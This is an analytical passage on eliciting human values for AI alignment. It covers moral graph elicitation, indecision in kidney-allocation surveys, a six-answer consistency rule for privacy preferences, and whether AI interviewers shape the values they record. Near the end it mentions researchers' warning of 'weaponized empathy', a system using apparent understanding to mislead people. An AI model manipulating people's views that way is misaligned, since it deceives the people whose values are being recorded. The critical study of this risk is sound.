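AI companies need to combine the values of many people, which individual interviews don't do. Anthropic's collective constitution drew on short statements that people had voted on. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that many of these statements, including one that says the AI should be fun, are too vague to guide a model. Their method, *moral graph elicitation*, is designed to get past slogans and abstract words. OpenAI supported the work through a programme on democratic input to AI.

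Participants first choose a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviews them about what the chatbot should consider. If a participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time they lived by that value, or about someone they admire for it and what that person would pay attention to. It summarises their answers on a *values card*. Different people's cards for honesty might list choosing precise words, admitting the limits of one's evidence or speaking from the heart. Ruth's card for privacy could show whether she objects to software or only to strangers.

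GPT-4 next writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants vote on whether the person in each story became wiser. The *moral graph* links two values if most voters agree that one is wiser than the other in that context. A ranking formula originally designed for web pages then scores a value higher if voters judged it wiser than other highly ranked values.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, who took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Participants also rated the process higher than similar groups rated the voting method behind Anthropic's constitution. This is good evidence of endorsement, at least shortly after the interview, but nobody checked whether people made decisions the way their cards described. OpenAI's more recent exercise, in which people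 scored criteria for replies, has the same limitation.

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mix of cards, some written for their own question and some for other questions, and had them choose the ones that would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are so general that they seem suitable for almost anything, which is the fault the researchers find with Anthropic's principles.

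### Letting people stay undecided

Every method so far pushes people towards an answer, even if they don't have one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this by asking two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also opt for a coin flip, and did so in 275 of its 930 answers.

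| How the researchers counted the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then left out | 89% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split equally between the patients | 77% |

If people flipped coins only when they considered the patients equally deserving, the bottom row should match the top one. For the rows to match, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient. The undecided people therefore seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that a person may be undecided because she finds both options bad, because each option is better in some way, or because she does not want to play god. A developer who treats all of these as a tie will misrepresent some people, so it helps to ask people why they chose the coin.

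Recording indecision doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it properly, as Dickerson and colleagues found when they trained models on people's coin flips.

### One question in three forms

Researchers can combine methods like these. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) has people fill in a general values questionnaire and then answer 120 questions about concrete scenarios, five of which are repeats with the options in a different order. This lets researchers compare people's stated principles with their judgements about cases and detect unstable answers within a session. A developer could add a second session and some real decisions.

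Suppose the developer wants to know whether an assistant may read its user's messages. In each of two sessions, two weeks apart, the user answers the question in three forms:

- **Principle:** Should helpful software be allowed to read people's private messages?
- **Concrete case:** An assistant that would save you an hour a week asks to read your messages. No human will see them. What do you choose?
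- **Recent decision:** The last time an app asked for access to your messages, photos or contacts, what did you choose?

The second session asks about the decision before that one, so that the two decisions are separate. People should check their phone's settings if they can, instead of relying on memory. The possible answers are "never", "ask each time", "always" and "I don't know".

The developer then counts how many of the six answers match the person's most common one, ignoring any "I don't know":

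- If five or six match, use the answer.
- If four match, or if each form got the same answer twice but the forms disagree, show the person the conflict, ask for reasons and repeat the questions later. Use the answer only if all three forms then agree.
- Otherwise, record that the person has no settled view.

| Person | Principle | Concrete case | Recent decision | Matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
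| Daniel | ask, ask | ask, always | ask, ask | 5 | Use "ask each time" |
| Ruth | ask, ask | ask, ask | always, always | 4 | Ask again |
| Mei | never, always | ask, never | always, ask | 2 | No settled view |

Someone who picked randomly among the three definite answers would rarely get five matches:

3 × [6 × (1/3)^5 × (2/3) + (1/3)^6] ≈ 0.05

Four or more would happen about 30% of the time, which is why four isn't enough. On the other hand, a person who has a settled view but departs from it 14% of the time, as people did on the hard kidney cases, would usually pass:

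0.86^6 + 6 × 0.14 × 0.86^5 ≈ 0.80

About 16% of such people would have to answer again, and the rule would wrongly record about 4% as having no settled view. These figures assume that departures are independent of one another. They would be too optimistic if a bad mood affected a whole session, and people who remember their earlier answers could look more settled than they are.

Nobody can pass by stating opinions alone, because two of the six answers are decisions. Ruth's answers conflict consistently, so the developer needs her reasons. She might explain that she tapped "always" without realising that staff could see her messages, and then change the setting. Her answers would then agree, and the assistant should ask each time. Or she might say that software ought to ask but that she would tap "always" again tomorrow. In that case, the developer should record that she has no settled view,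 and the assistant should do whatever is easiest to reverse.

The cut-offs are only a starting point, which a developer could test by comparing people's answers with the settings they later choose on a real assistant. If the answers that passed predict those settings no better than the answers that failed, the extra questions were not worth asking. The rule also works only for familiar choices. Hardly anyone has recently decided who should get a kidney, and nobody has decided whether to become a computer copy.

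### Whether the interviewer supplies the values

Showing Ruth her conflicting answers could create the view that the developer then records. Critics can raise this objection to any method that guides people's reflection, and it's serious for moral graphs. GPT-4 writes the stories so that each change of values looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then vote on whether it is one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and say they don't know by how much.

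Conversation can change what people say. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four of 20 people changed their opinions while discussing kidney allocation, and describes this as learning. It may have been learning, but an interviewer with an agenda could produce the same result. People may also put too much trust in an AI that seems to understand them. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, although its predictions had been only moderately accurate. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding to mislead people.

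Gregory and colleagues concede that every method of eliciting values, including their own, affects those values, but reply that theirs at least records what people considered and how they weighed it. Asking people to name a single price does not. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an ordinary survey is neutral. It is less reassuring when the company running the interviews also sells the product, because the record protects people only if someone independent can examine it.

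Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed by GPT-4 influenced people's answers and found no sign that it did. On average, people it had interviewed answered the test questions in much the same way as people who had only written a paragraph. But any changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average, and five minutes of questions is a much weaker influence than a story written to make a change look wise.

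A better test would reverse the stories. Half the participants could read about someone who moves from obeying a religious leader to making her own choice, and the other half about someone who moves the opposite way for equally good reasons. If most people in both groups said the character had become wiser, their votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than their own values. Asking participants again two weeks later wouldn't be enough, because a value the interviewer had successfully implanted would persist.
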